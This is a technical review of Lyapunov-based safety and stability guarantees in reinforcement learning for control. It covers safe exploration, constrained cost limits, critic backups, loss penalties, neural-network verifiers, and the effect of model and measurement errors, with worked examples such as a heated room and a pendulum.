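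This conclusion does not follow, because their proof uses a different V for each set of gains. A sublevel set of one V need not be forward invariant under a policy that lowers a different V. Suppose policy A moves the state (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) and policy B moves it to (0, 2x₁). Either policy alone brings every state to the target within two steps. But if the learner alternates between them, starting with A from (0, 1), the state moves to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, doubling at each step. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, warn that arbitrary switching between stabilising policies gives no guarantee in general. Perkins and Barto avoid the problem because both of their controllers lower the same V.

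Tsai and colleagues simulated 40 quadcopter flights with each of four policies. No flight ended unsafely, even with the policy that chose gains at random and switched about 987 times in 1,000 steps. The trained policy switched only 27 times on average and earned a higher return than random choice (−1,873 against −2,353). With no failures in 40 independent flights, a policy's failure rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. The researchers also did not test a learner without the restriction, so we cannot tell how many failures the restriction prevented.

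### Exploring inside a region that grows

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) start with only a rough model of the system, a Lyapunov function and a policy that works near the target. The learner then collects data to correct the model, but only in states from which it can already show that it will return to the target.

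The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the next state with an error bar that is narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere. The error bar takes the place of the disturbance size d in the one-step rise bound c = Ld, but it shrinks as data come in.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Improve the policy using the current model.
2. For each state on a fine grid, compute the highest value that V could have after one step.
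3. Find the highest level b such that this worst case is below V(x) at every grid state with V(x) ≤ b, with a margin to cover the states between grid points. The sublevel set for b is the certified region.
4. Consider all states in the region, and all actions that would keep the next state in the region even in the worst case. Pick the combination with the widest error bar.
5. Drive the system to that state with the current policy, try the action and add the measurement to the model.

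Suppose the model of the heated room predicts that an error of 4 degrees will fall to 3, plus or minus 1.5. The worst case is 4.5, so with V(x) = |x| the certified region cannot include 4 degrees. If measurements at smaller errors reduce the uncertainty to 0.6, the worst case becomes 3.6 and the region can grow. Very close to the target, V is smaller than any realistic uncertainty, so the method relies on the initial policy there.

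With a probability the designer chooses, such as 95%, every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment takes the system out of the region of attraction. This probability covers all of training, and any policy the algorithm returns is safe to use afterwards within its certified region. The theorem assumes that the system has no random disturbances, f and the policy have known Lipschitz constants, and the error bars are correct at all states and actions simultaneously. For a Gaussian process, the last assumption holds if the designer knows a limit on how irregular the model's error can be. An idealised version of the algorithm explores almost as far as a learner that knows the next value of V to within a small tolerance. However, this version has to solve an optimisation problem that is intractable in general.

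Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger, the neural-network policy performed far better than the initial one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

The experiment does not have the full guarantee, because the researchers used error bars of two standard deviations instead of the theoretical ones, which were too conservative for efficient learning. As they acknowledge, the decrease condition is then likely to hold at each state separately, but not necessarily at all states together, which forward invariance requires.

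They also used the value function J as V, reasoning that value functions are Lyapunov functions when costs are positive. This can fail with discounting, as the earlier examples showed, but a poor J does not endanger the system here. The algorithm checks directly that V decreases, so it would certify a smaller region.

### Limiting expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has an ordinary cost, which the learner minimises, and a constraint cost d(x) ≥ 0. The expected sum of the constraint costs from the starting state x₀ must not exceed a limit d₀. For example, a delivery robot might be allowed to cross rough ground only a few times per trip. Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends within a fixed number of steps and that the learner starts with a baseline policy that stays within the limit.

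They define a Lyapunov function for the baseline as a non-negative V that is 0 when the run ends, is at most d₀ at x₀, and satisfies

d(x) + E[V(x+)] ≤ V(x)

at every other state. V works like a budget. The budget at x has to cover the constraint cost there plus the average budget at the next state.

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality with the same V also stays within the limit. Its expected V starts at V(x₀), falls at each step by at least the expected constraint cost, and never drops below 0. The expected constraint costs therefore add up to at most V(x₀), which is at most d₀.

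The obvious choice for V is the baseline's own expected future constraint cost, but this leaves little room for improvement. At every state, the new policy would have to choose actions that are on average no riskier than the baseline's. Chow and colleagues therefore add a slack term ε(x) ≥ 0 to the constraint cost before computing V. The permitted policies are then those with

E[V(x+)] under the new policy ≤ E[V(x+)] under the baseline + ε(x)

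at every state. The slack comes out of the part of the limit that the baseline leaves unused. If it is the same everywhere, its largest possible value is

ε = (d₀ − D)/N,

where D is the baseline's expected constraint cost and N is its expected number of steps. With a limit of 5, a baseline that uses 2 and runs of 60 steps on average, ε is 0.05. If we instead maximise the sum of the slack over all states, all of it goes to the state the baseline visits least, because slack there uses up the least of the limit.

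The algorithm looks for the best permitted policy, makes it the new baseline, recomputes V and repeats. The old baseline is always among the permitted policies, so the ordinary cost never rises between rounds. If the algorithm computes all expected values exactly, every policy it produces respects the limit, both during and after training. The permitted set is certain to contain an optimal policy only if the baseline is already close to one, which is hard to check.

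A limit on expected cost does not guarantee that every trajectory stays in a given set. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit d₀ is 5, a policy may avoid all obstacles in 95 runs out of 100 and hit 100 obstacles in each of the other five. The limit still bounds the chance of a very bad run, because a non-negative total cost that averages at most 5 can reach 50 in at most 10% of runs. If failure ends the run with a constraint cost of 1 and all other states have a cost of zero, d₀ is the highest permitted probability of failure.

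Setting d₀ = 0 is the only way to recover a forward-invariant set. V is then 0 at the initial state. From any state with V = 0, a permitted policy will, with probability one, incur no constraint cost and move to another state with V = 0. But this requires a baseline policy that never fails.

Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a 25 × 25 grid in which 5% of moves went in a random direction. The learner had to reach a destination quickly while crossing at most five obstacle cells on average. When the algorithms were given the transition probabilities, the one described above stayed within the limit at every obstacle density and found good routes. Four older methods with more conservative constraints were also safe, but barely improved on the starting policy.

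Another common approach, the Lagrangian method, adds the constraint cost, weighted by a multiplier, to the objective and searches for the multiplier value that keeps the policy within the limit. It found near-optimal routes in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser.

The researchers then replaced exact values with neural networks and started from random policies, so the assumption of a safe baseline no longer held. Once their algorithms found a safe policy, all later policies in these experiments were safe. The Lagrangian method often earned less reward, was more prone to breaking the limit during training and was sensitive to its starting point. The safety guarantee depends on the errors in the learned values being small, so these results with neural networks are experimental findings.

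### Making the critic fall

Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function. Some researchers require the critic to behave like a Lyapunov function.

Osinenko and colleagues give the learner a backup policy that is known to stabilise the system, such as a conventional controller. Their critic estimates the total cost of taking an action in a state. At each step, the algorithm tries to refit the critic so that the new estimate is at least a fixed amount ν below the last accepted one and lies between two fixed multiples of |x|². If the fit succeeds, the algorithm accepts it and the learner acts. Otherwise, the critic keeps its old weights and the backup policy acts.

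An accepted estimate cannot be negative, and each is at least ν lower than the one before. With a first estimate of 100 and ν = 0.1, the algorithm can accept at most about 1,000 estimates. After the last one, the backup policy acts alone and brings the system to the target region. The guarantee therefore comes from the backup policy, while the critic limits how often the learner may override it. A smaller ν allows more overrides but can delay the system's arrival.

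This guarantee holds in every training run, including the first, and requires no model of the system. However, it requires a backup policy that works from every state, and it does not keep the system in a safe set the designer has chosen. The algorithm tests the critic only after the system has moved, so it cannot stop a single action from taking the system past a limit. If the backup policy satisfies a stronger stability condition, all excursions are bounded, but the bound could still be larger than the safe set.

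In simulations of a mobile robot, a standard learning algorithm without the two conditions or the backup never reached the target. A modified version that used the conditions only to decide when to update its reference critic succeeded in some runs. The full method did much better than both and improved on the backup policy.

### Adding the condition to the loss

*LC-SAC* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) derives V from a linear model and does not use a backup policy. It first fits the model to flights or runs recorded under a conventional controller. The model's state vector z contains the tracking errors and several nonlinear functions of them, so the model captures some of the nonlinearity. Standard methods then give a quadratic V for the linear model z+ = Az + Bu.

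They then train the policy with SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and add a penalty to the actor's loss. For each state in a training batch, the algorithm predicts the next z and records how much V would rise, counting a fall as 0. The penalty is the average of the largest quarter of these rises, multiplied by a weight. As in the Lagrangian method, the weight increases while the average is above a tolerance of one millionth, up to a maximum of 50.

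If V never rises, the fitted model's state is only guaranteed to stay in a sublevel set of V, so Kushwaha and Biron claim too much when they say the model is asymptotically stable. They prove exponential convergence for a version that requires V to fall by a fixed fraction at each step, but their experiments do not use that version.

They also acknowledge that extending any result to the real system would require analyzing the model's errors. They deliberately introduced one such error when the fitted matrix A described a system that grows by itself, by dividing the whole matrix by its growth factor. This factor was 1.31 for a cart balancing a pole. In one dimension, the division changes x+ = 1.31x + u to x+ = x + u. With the action u = −0.2x, the rescaled model gives x+ = 0.8x, so V = x² falls, but the original model gives x+ = 1.11x, so V rises.

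The experiments compare plain SAC with the penalty on the worst quarter, a penalty on the average rise, and a version that puts V into the reward instead. These are the best returns in evaluation, averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations:

| Task | SAC | Worst-quarter penalty | Average penalty | V in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, fixed target | 106 ± 52 | 110 ± 44 | 132 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |
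| Cart and pole, moving target | 113 ± 52 | 116 ± 43 | 141 ± 1 | 137 ± 3 |
| Quadrotor in 2D, fixed target | 124 ± 16 | 113 ± 15 | 116 ± 15 | 67 ± 39 |
| Quadrotor in 2D, moving target | 196 ± 11 | 181 ± 14 | 189 ± 7 | 46 ± 41 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, fixed target | 166 ± 23 | 151 ± 5 | 146 ± 16 | 12 ± 12 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, moving target | 147 ± 10 | 126 ± 7 | 136 ± 14 | 8 ± 2 |

The penalty on the average rise made training on the cart much more reliable, mainly by preventing the occasional run in which SAC learned almost nothing. On the quadrotors, both penalties lowered the mean return by 4% to 15%. The constrained learners matched or exceeded SAC only on the cart, although Kushwaha and Biron write that they do so when the target is fixed.

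They conclude from the last column that a hard constraint is essential. But their own constraint is also a penalty, with an adjustable weight that has a maximum. The reward version failed because its automatically chosen weight made the Lyapunov term overwhelm the task reward, so the comparison is stronger evidence that a badly scaled weight is harmful than that a hard constraint is necessary. High returns also don't show that a policy is safe, as the CartPole experiment demonstrated.

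### How many trajectories would prove stability?

If no model is available, we might hope to establish stability from recorded trajectories alone. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, give a formula for how many are needed. They use the bounded cost ℓ(x) = min(|x|², ℓmax) and a function V that lies between two positive multiples of ℓ, the larger being kℓ. From N independent trajectories of T steps each, they compute the average of

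V(x+) − V(x) + aℓ(x)

over all steps, where a is a positive constant. If this average is at most −δ and T is large enough, their theorem says that the expected value of |x|² converges to 0, with a confidence of at least

1 − exp(−2N(δ′/B)²), where B = (2k + a)ℓmax.

Here δ′ is what remains of δ after correcting for the finite length of the trajectories. If δ′ were a tenth of B, 150 trajectories would give 95% confidence. For a fixed δ′, the required number grows with the square of B, and therefore of ℓmax. A lower cap on the cost would reduce the number of trajectories needed, but it would also give the learner less information about distant states.

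The theorem's conditions, however, contradict each other. Along one trajectory, the changes in V add up to its last value minus its first, because everything in between cancels. This difference is at least −kℓmax, so the average over T steps cannot be lower than −kℓmax/T. But the theorem requires T to be so large that δ is at least

(k + a)ℓmax/T^(1−θ),

where θ is between 0 and 1 and describes how slowly the system settles into its long-run behaviour. This is more than kℓmax/T for every T, so no data can satisfy both conditions. The values in the paper's experiment illustrate the mismatch. With δ = 0.0001, a = 0.005, ℓmax = 1,000 and k at least 0.01, each trajectory would need at least 150,000 steps, whereas the researchers used 250.

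More trajectories or a better V would not help. In the long run, the distribution of states stops changing, so the average change in V is 0. The condition then requires the long-run average of ℓ to be 0, which is almost the same as the stability it was supposed to prove. A finite sample can show that a non-negative average is small, but not that it is exactly 0.

The same kind of data does support a weaker claim. With 150 independent trajectories, we can be 95% confident that the expected average cost over the first T steps is at most 0.1ℓmax above the observed average. Like Chow and colleagues' limit, this bound is on an average over runs, and it applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as those in the sample.

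Han and colleagues also derive a learning algorithm from their condition. In a simulation of a cart with a pole, their algorithm brought the system to rest from several starting positions, while the standard algorithm REINFORCE let the cart drift and the pole oscillate. The contradiction in the theorem does not affect this result, but the experiment cannot provide the missing guarantee.

### Can a penalty or a sample replace a proof?

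Critics of these training methods object that neither a penalty nor a condition checked at sampled states guarantees that every state satisfies the Lyapunov condition. In the experimental cases that Kushwaha and Biron list, the average violation levelled off between 0.004 and 0.099, thousands of times the tolerance of one millionth.

Sampling also misses states the learner rarely visits. Even along simulated trajectories, violations of the Lyapunov condition can be common. Gill and Constantinescu (2025) plotted these violations for three learned Lyapunov functions in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* and found many more for two earlier methods than for their own. They say their function would have the largest region of attraction of the three, but only if further conditions were shown to hold.

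Kushwaha and Biron reply that each training step moves the policy toward satisfying the Lyapunov condition. Where V would rise, a small enough step on the penalty alone reduces the rise, and where V already falls, the penalty leaves the learner free to pursue reward. But this argument covers only one state and one term of the loss. A step that reduces the rise at one state can increase it at another, and the reward term can push the policy toward violating the condition. Kushwaha and Biron note that the usual proof that such a scheme satisfies its constraint requires a convex problem, and that training a neural network is not convex.

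Han and colleagues defend sampling because checking V on a grid quickly becomes infeasible as the number of state coordinates grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who use a grid, acknowledge this. With ten grid points per coordinate, a pendulum needs 100 points and the 12-coordinate quadrotor needs a trillion. This is a good reason to train on samples, but the result is still not a proof.

An algorithm can train a policy with a penalty and still prove that it is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm uses a fixed-weight penalty for violating the Lyapunov condition, and the trained policy may still violate it. Safety does not depend on the penalty, because the algorithm computes the certified region for the new policy after training. If the new region is smaller than the old one, the learner can go back to the previous policy.

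## How is a learned Lyapunov function checked over a whole region?

A trained V that falls at a million sampled states could still rise at states between them. In many dimensions, the samples can easily miss a region that is wide in every direction. In a ten-dimensional box, a smaller box with sides 30% as long takes up 0.3¹⁰ of the volume, or about 0.0006%, so a uniform random sample lands in it about once in 170,000 tries.

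### From grid points to the states between them

To say anything about the states in between, we need a limit on how quickly the condition can change from one state to the next. Let D(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x) be the change in V in one step, and suppose D has Lipschitz constant L. We lay a grid over the region so that no state is farther than τ from a grid point. For any state x with nearest grid point g,

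D(x) ≤ D(g) + L|x − g| ≤ D(g) + Lτ.

If D is below −Lτ at every grid point, it is negative throughout the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm relies on such a margin.

We can find L by bounding the two terms of D separately. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V and the closed-loop system f has Lipschitz constant L_f, then V(f(x)) changes by at most L_V L_f per unit of distance and V(x) by at most L_V, so we can take L = L_V(L_f + 1).

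The system x+ = 0.8x with V(x) = |x| has D(x) = −0.2|x|, and the recipe gives L = 1.8. If we check the states from 0.1 to 1, the lowest grid point can be at 0.1 + τ, where D is −0.02 − 0.2τ. This is below −1.8τ only if τ is less than 0.0125, so an even grid needs 37 points.

Most of these points are unnecessary. V(f(x)) and V(x) rise together, so D changes by only 0.2 per unit of distance. With L = 0.2, a single grid point at 0.55 is enough, because D is −0.11 there, which is below −Lτ = −0.09. Even with L = 1.8, 11 points are enough if the grid is uneven. D is more negative farther from the target, so one point can cover any interval whose upper end is less than 1.25 times its lower end.

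Extra dimensions multiply the number of points. They also move the corners of each grid cell away from its centre, by a factor of √n for n coordinates, so the cells have to shrink as well. If every coordinate runs from −1 to 1 and τ is 0.01, an even grid needs about (100√n)ⁿ points:

| State coordinates | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

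At a billion points per second, the last grid would take about 1,300 years.

### Bounding a whole box

Neural-network verifiers bound the condition over a whole box of states and subdivide only where the bound is too loose. In their tutorial on one such program, α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Write the condition as a function F that has to be positive, such as F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x)), and break it down into elementary operations.
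2. Look for a counterexample by following F downhill from many starting states. If one turns up, the condition is false.
3. Enclose each nonlinear operation between two linear functions that are valid on the whole box. Working backwards from the output to the state, combine them into one linear function that is never above F on the box.
4. Compute the lowest value of this linear function, which it takes at a corner. If that value is positive, F is positive throughout the box.
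5. Otherwise, cut the box in two and return to step 3 with each half.

The program stops when every box has passed, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. If time runs out, the condition may still be true.

Smaller boxes help because the linear functions fit more closely. For example, the activation function ReLU replaces negative inputs with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. For inputs between −1 and 1, it lies between 0 and the line (x + 1)/2, which leaves a gap of 0.5 at x = 0. If we cut the interval at 0, ReLU is a straight line on each half and the gap disappears.

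Linear functions also preserve the relationship between quantities that depend on the same state. In the example x+ = 0.8x, let x lie between 0.5 and 1. Then V(x) is between 0.5 and 1, and V(f(x)) is between 0.4 and 0.8. Subtracting these ranges shows only that F = V(x) − V(f(x)) is at least −0.3. The linear method computes F = x − 0.8x = 0.2x, which is at least 0.1. The same method can check all states from 0.1 to 1 as a single box.

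The choice of which side to cut also matters. One rule is to cut the longest side. Another is to multiply the length of each side by the slope of the linear bound in that direction and cut the side with the largest product. The calculation for each box doesn't depend on the others, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

### Solvers for logical formulas

Another approach is to give a solver such as dReal a logical formula over real numbers for a violation, such as "x is in the region and V(f(x)) ≥ V(x)". If the solver shows that no x satisfies the formula, the condition holds throughout the region. dReal works to a small tolerance, so when it reports a possible violation, the condition may only have come close to failing.

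dReal accepts a wide range of formulas, including trigonometric functions. Other exact methods are more specialised. As Li and colleagues note, mixed-integer programming suits fairly shallow networks with ReLU-type activations, and sum-of-squares methods need polynomials.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, compared dReal and α,β-CROWN with a verifier of their own. They work in continuous time, where V has to fall along the direction of motion, but the search over boxes is the same. They build V as a network with a prescribed Lipschitz constant, which also gives them limits on its curvature. In one dimension, for an interval with midpoint m and half-width v, this yields

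F(x) ≥ F(m) − |F′(m)|v − ½Hv²,

where H is the largest possible size of the second derivative. The slope at m is known exactly, so the uncertain part shrinks with v² instead of v. In the worst case, halving the tolerance then multiplies the number of boxes by 2^(n/2) instead of 2ⁿ, which is 16 instead of 256 for eight coordinates. The growth is slower but still exponential.

For a pendulum, dReal took 0.06 seconds to show that a two-layer V is positive away from the target, 55 seconds for three layers and more than an hour for four. α,β-CROWN took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds. To show that the two-layer V decreases, α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds, while dReal timed out in two of four trials. Wei and colleagues' verifier took 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, so faster hardware does not fully explain its advantage over dReal. Its advantage over α,β-CROWN on the decrease condition is less clear, because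 α,β-CROWN stopped with errors on their other five systems.

Their verifier also reports success when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of F are within a tolerance δ of each other. In that case, it may have proved only that F is at least −δ. For the decrease condition, this is harmless if the required rate of decrease is larger than δ.

### From boxes to sublevel sets

α,β-CROWN searches boxes, but the set we want to certify is usually a sublevel set with curved edges. Requiring V to fall in the whole box often fails, for example because the system diverges from some of the corners. Li and colleagues therefore also let a state pass if V(x) is at least b, which puts it outside the set to be certified. At all other states, the verifier checks their two requirements from earlier, that V falls by a fixed fraction and that the next state is in the box.

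The second requirement is especially important for a neural network, because training does little to constrain its values outside the box. In continuous time, it is enough to check that the motion does not point outwards on the parts of the box's faces where V is low. A discrete step can jump over the faces, so the check must cover every state in the sublevel set.

If the system has disturbances, the boxes cover pairs of a state x and a disturbance w, so each coordinate of w adds a dimension to the search. The verifier checks V(x+) ≤ ρV(x) + c instead of a plain decrease, and the level b must then be at least the ultimate bound.

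### Close to the target

The system stays at its target once it gets there, so D is 0 at the target. Nearby, D is negative but tiny, and even a slightly loose bound fails on any box that contains the target. In the example with L = 1.8, we needed 11 intervals to cover the range from 1 down to 0.1. Getting down to 0.01 takes 21, and no finite number reaches 0.

The simplest remedy is to add a small tolerance to the decrease condition. One example in Li and colleagues' tutorial requires only V(f(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001. This allows V to rise by less than 0.000001 in one step, so it proves only that V approaches or falls below 0.00001, not that the state converges to the target.

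Wei and colleagues leave a ball around the target out of the main check, with a radius of 0.3 for the pendulum, and check separately that the ball lies inside the certified set. Their systems have persistent disturbances, so they do not aim for convergence to a single point. In discrete time, we would also need a limit on how far V can rise in one step from inside the ball, which Fici and Ducard's proof lacked.

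Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, proves convergence all the way to the target, again in continuous time. His Lyapunov function has the form

V(x) = V₀(x) × exp(N(x) − N(0)),

where V₀ is a function already known to decrease close to the target and N is a neural network. The exponential is always positive and equals 1 at the target. Whatever the network learns, V is therefore positive away from the target and falls in some neighbourhood of it.

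Liu then checks D/V, the relative change in V. In our example, D shrinks to 0 near the target, but D/V is −0.2 at every state except the target itself, so the margin doesn't disappear. Inside a small ball around the target, he calculates how much the network and the system's higher-order terms could change D/V, and chooses a radius at which they cannot make it positive. A verifier checks the states outside the ball.

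This also works for some systems whose linear approximation doesn't determine stability. One of Liu's examples moves at a speed roughly proportional to the cube of its distance from the target. Its speed relative to that distance therefore shrinks with the square of the distance, so he divides by that square as well. The cubic part of this system has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Liu certified a region for the system in 346 seconds with dReal and 53 seconds with α,β-CROWN. For a model of two connected power generators, the times were 1,045 and 20 seconds. Both systems have two coordinates. dReal used 48 parallel jobs and α,β-CROWN used a data-centre GPU, so the differences in time reflect hardware as well as methods.

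### Finding the whole safe region under disturbances

A verifier can only confirm or reject a candidate V, so if V's sublevel sets are badly shaped, the certified region will be small however good the verifier is. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) defines a function whose sublevel sets fill the largest possible region, which contains every state from which the system stays safe and converges to a target set under all admissible disturbances.

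Different disturbances lead from one starting state to different next states. Serry and colleagues therefore follow the set R_k of all states that the system could be in after k steps, and give each set the cost

Ψ(R) = (largest γ in R) × (largest α in R).

Here α is 0 in the target set and grows with the distance from it. γ is at least some positive constant at safe states and infinite at unsafe ones. The value of the starting state is the undiscounted sum Ψ(R₀) + Ψ(R₁) + …, which, under the stability assumption, is finite exactly in the desired region. The sum is infinite if any disturbance sequence leads to an unsafe state or if the worst-case distance from the target set does not shrink to 0.

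For x+ = 0.8x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, some disturbance sequence keeps the state from settling at 0 from every starting state, so the sum is infinite everywhere if the target is 0. If the target set is |x| ≤ 0.5, the worst-case distance from the set shrinks by a fifth at each step. With no unsafe states, γ = 1 and α equal to the distance from the set, the value outside the set is 5(|x| − 0.5).

This value falls at each step by at least the cost of the current state, whatever the disturbance, so it is a Lyapunov function. It grows without limit towards the edge of the region, so Serry and colleagues train a network to approximate 1 − exp(−value), which is below 1 everywhere inside the region and nowhere else. This quantity is bounded, but it avoids the problem with bounded rewards because the costs themselves have no upper limit, and transforming their sum changes the level that defines each sublevel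 set but not the set's shape.

Training uses simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 random disturbance sequences, which may miss the worst one. The trained network is therefore only a candidate, and they verify it in three stages:

1. Standard Lyapunov analysis certifies a small ellipsoid around the target, xᵀPx ≤ c₁.
2. A verifier extends the ellipsoid to a higher level c₂. At every state between the two levels and for every disturbance, it checks that xᵀPx falls by at least a fixed amount, the state is safe and the next state stays in the box.
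3. The verifier then turns to the network and two of its levels, w₁ and w₂. It checks that all states below w₁ lie in the larger ellipsoid and that no step from them takes the network's output above w₂. Between w₁ and w₂, it repeats the checks from stage 2 with the network in place of xᵀPx.

The set where the network's output is at most w₂ is then safe and forward invariant, and every trajectory in it converges to the target. The output may rise near the target, but stage 3, the extra check that discrete time requires, limits how much.

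The method certified regions for four systems with disturbances, three with two coordinates and one with three. The three-coordinate system is a rod that has to stay within limits on its angle, speed and torque, although its pivot position is uncertain by 4% of the rod's length. Verification took 20 to 43 seconds on a data-centre GPU, much less time than training. Serry and colleagues also trained networks without disturbances for three of the systems. These networks gave larger certified regions when the verifier also ignored disturbances, but two of the three failed verification when it included them. The ellipsoids from stage 2 still passed for all three systems, though they covered smaller regions than the networks trained with disturbances.

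*Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains* (Serry, Sivaranjani and Liu, 2026) applies the same idea to a system without disturbances whose policy has not been chosen. R_k is now the set of states that the controller could reach in k steps, and the sum uses the smallest value of α on each set instead of the largest. The sum is finite exactly when some sequence of permitted actions brings the system to the target set. A network that approximates this sum would still have to pass a check like the one above before it could certify anything.

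### How large a system can a verifier handle?

Certified regions can cover much of the state space in small systems. Wei and colleagues report that the regions for their learned policies cover 72% to 75% of a pendulum's permitted states, compared with 29% for an earlier neural method and 23% for a standard linear controller. For a vehicle following a circular path, their regions cover 62% to 64%, compared with 44% for the neural method and 51% for the linear controller.

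These percentages depend on a level of V that they choose from sampled states on the boundary of the permitted range. V could be lower at boundary states between the samples, and their three conditions for formal verification do not include a check of those states. Lowering the level by the grid margin would fix this. If V has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and every boundary state is within 0.005 of a sample, lowering the pendulum's level from 1.19 to 1.18 would be enough.

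Running times rise steeply with the number of coordinates. Wei and colleagues measured these times for checking that a two-layer V decreases:

| System | Coordinates | dReal | Their verifier, CPU | Their verifier, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 3.8 s | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 989 s or timed out | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 107 s or timed out | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
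| Cart and pole | 4 | over 4 h | 89 s | 13 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | over 6 h | 1.9 h | 8.4 min |
| SCARA arm, a factory robot | 8 | over 12 h | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

On the GPU, going from four coordinates to six multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. The systems differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough guide. If each further pair of coordinates multiplied the time by 68, ten coordinates would take about 27 days, and a drone with all 12 coordinates would take about five years.

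Designers can train functions that are easier to verify. Halving the Lipschitz constant of V cut the verification time for the arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. Wei and colleagues warn against flattening V too much, because a flatter V also decreases less, which makes the same tolerance larger relative to the decrease. Li and colleagues recommend using the verifier's bounds as a training loss, so that training directly raises the lower bound that the verifier can prove. For a drone in a vertical plane, a function trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

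For a ten-dimensional system, Liu resorted to sampling. About 524,000 of his roughly one million random states were in the candidate region, and V fell by the required margin at all of them. He calls this numerical evidence, not a certificate, and says high-dimensional systems remain challenging for both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

The largest system for which the check was completed in these studies is the SCARA arm, which has eight coordinates, but that result is for continuous time. In discrete time, Long and colleagues used multi-step certificates to certify a drone moving in a vertical plane, a system with six coordinates and no disturbances. The largest discrete-time system certified with disturbances in these studies is the rod, which has three coordinates.

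## What happens when the model, the measurements or the disturbance bound is wrong?

A verifier's proof that V decreases in a model applies to the real machine only if four assumptions hold: the model's error is bounded, the controller knows the state, no disturbance exceeds its stated bound, and the safe set excludes everything harmful. If one of the first three fails slightly, the inequality V(x+) ≤ ρV(x) + c often still holds with a larger ρ or c. The inequality does not depend on the fourth assumption, so it can hold even when the safe set includes harmful states.

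The heated room, with ρ = 0.5 and c = 1, had an ultimate bound of 2 degrees. Each row of this table changes one thing:

| What is wrong | Change in the inequality | Ultimate bound |
|---|---|---|
| The heating is up to 0.2 degrees a minute stronger or weaker than modelled | c = 1.2 | 2.4 degrees |
| The heating removes only 30% of the error per minute | ρ = 0.7 | 3.3 degrees |
| The heating has broken down | ρ = 1 | none |
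| The thermometer is off by up to 1 degree | c = 1.5 | 3 degrees |
| Disturbances reach 2 degrees a minute | c = 2 | 4 degrees |
| The heater leaks carbon monoxide | none | 2 degrees |

The policy corrects half of the deviation the thermometer shows, so half of any measurement error enters the next state. If the thermometer always reads 1 degree too low and the sun adds 1 degree every minute, the room settles 3 degrees too warm, but the thermometer shows it as only 2.

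A single violation of the disturbance bound does less damage. One burst of 2 degrees can take the room from 2 degrees off target to 3, and three minutes later the error is at most 2.125 degrees. This recovery is guaranteed only if the inequality also holds outside the certified set. If the proof covers only errors up to 2.5 degrees, it doesn't guarantee recovery once the room is 3 degrees off.

In the last row, the proof is still correct and the room stays within 2 degrees of its target, so an alarm that monitors V would not go off even as the air becomes poisonous.

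### Certificates in a learned representation

Verification time rises steeply with the number of coordinates, which is a reason to verify a smaller system instead. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder E, typically a neural network, to compress the state x into a shorter list of numbers z = E(x). A second model, z+ = g(z), predicts the next value of z under the policy. The policy and the Lyapunov function V both take only z as input.

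Let γ_z be the largest distance, over all states in some region, between the encoded true next state E(x+) and the prediction g(E(x)). (The paper writes γ, which is the discount factor here.) If V has Lipschitz constant L and shrinks by the factor ρ in the small model, this error acts like a disturbance of size γ_z:

V(E(x+)) ≤ ρV(E(x)) + Lγ_z.

A sublevel set is guaranteed to be forward invariant only if its level is at least Lγ_z/(1 − ρ) and the set lies inside the region where γ_z is valid.

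The researchers tried this on a cart balancing a pole, compressing its four coordinates to two. They estimated L = 25.6, γ_z = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85, which puts the lowest invariant level at about 3.1. The largest sublevel set that fit inside the region had level 6.71. If γ_z had been a little more than twice as large, no level would have met both conditions. Because they estimated these constants on grids, over regions inferred from simulated runs, they present the experiment as an illustration, not a verified result. In simulation, the cart and pole converged from a much larger set of starting states than the theorem identifies, and to a much smaller final set.

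A representation can have a small γ_z and still leave out important parts of the state. Suppose the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. For a given push on the cart, neither the cart's position nor its speed affects how the pole moves, so a model can predict z perfectly and γ_z can be 0. A proof using V can then show that the pole converges to upright even if the cart rolls steadily off the end of its track. More generally, an encoder that reduces the number of coordinates must map some different states to the same z, and a bound on V(z) does not distinguish between them. In the experiment, the cart did return to its target, but the theorem does not explain why.

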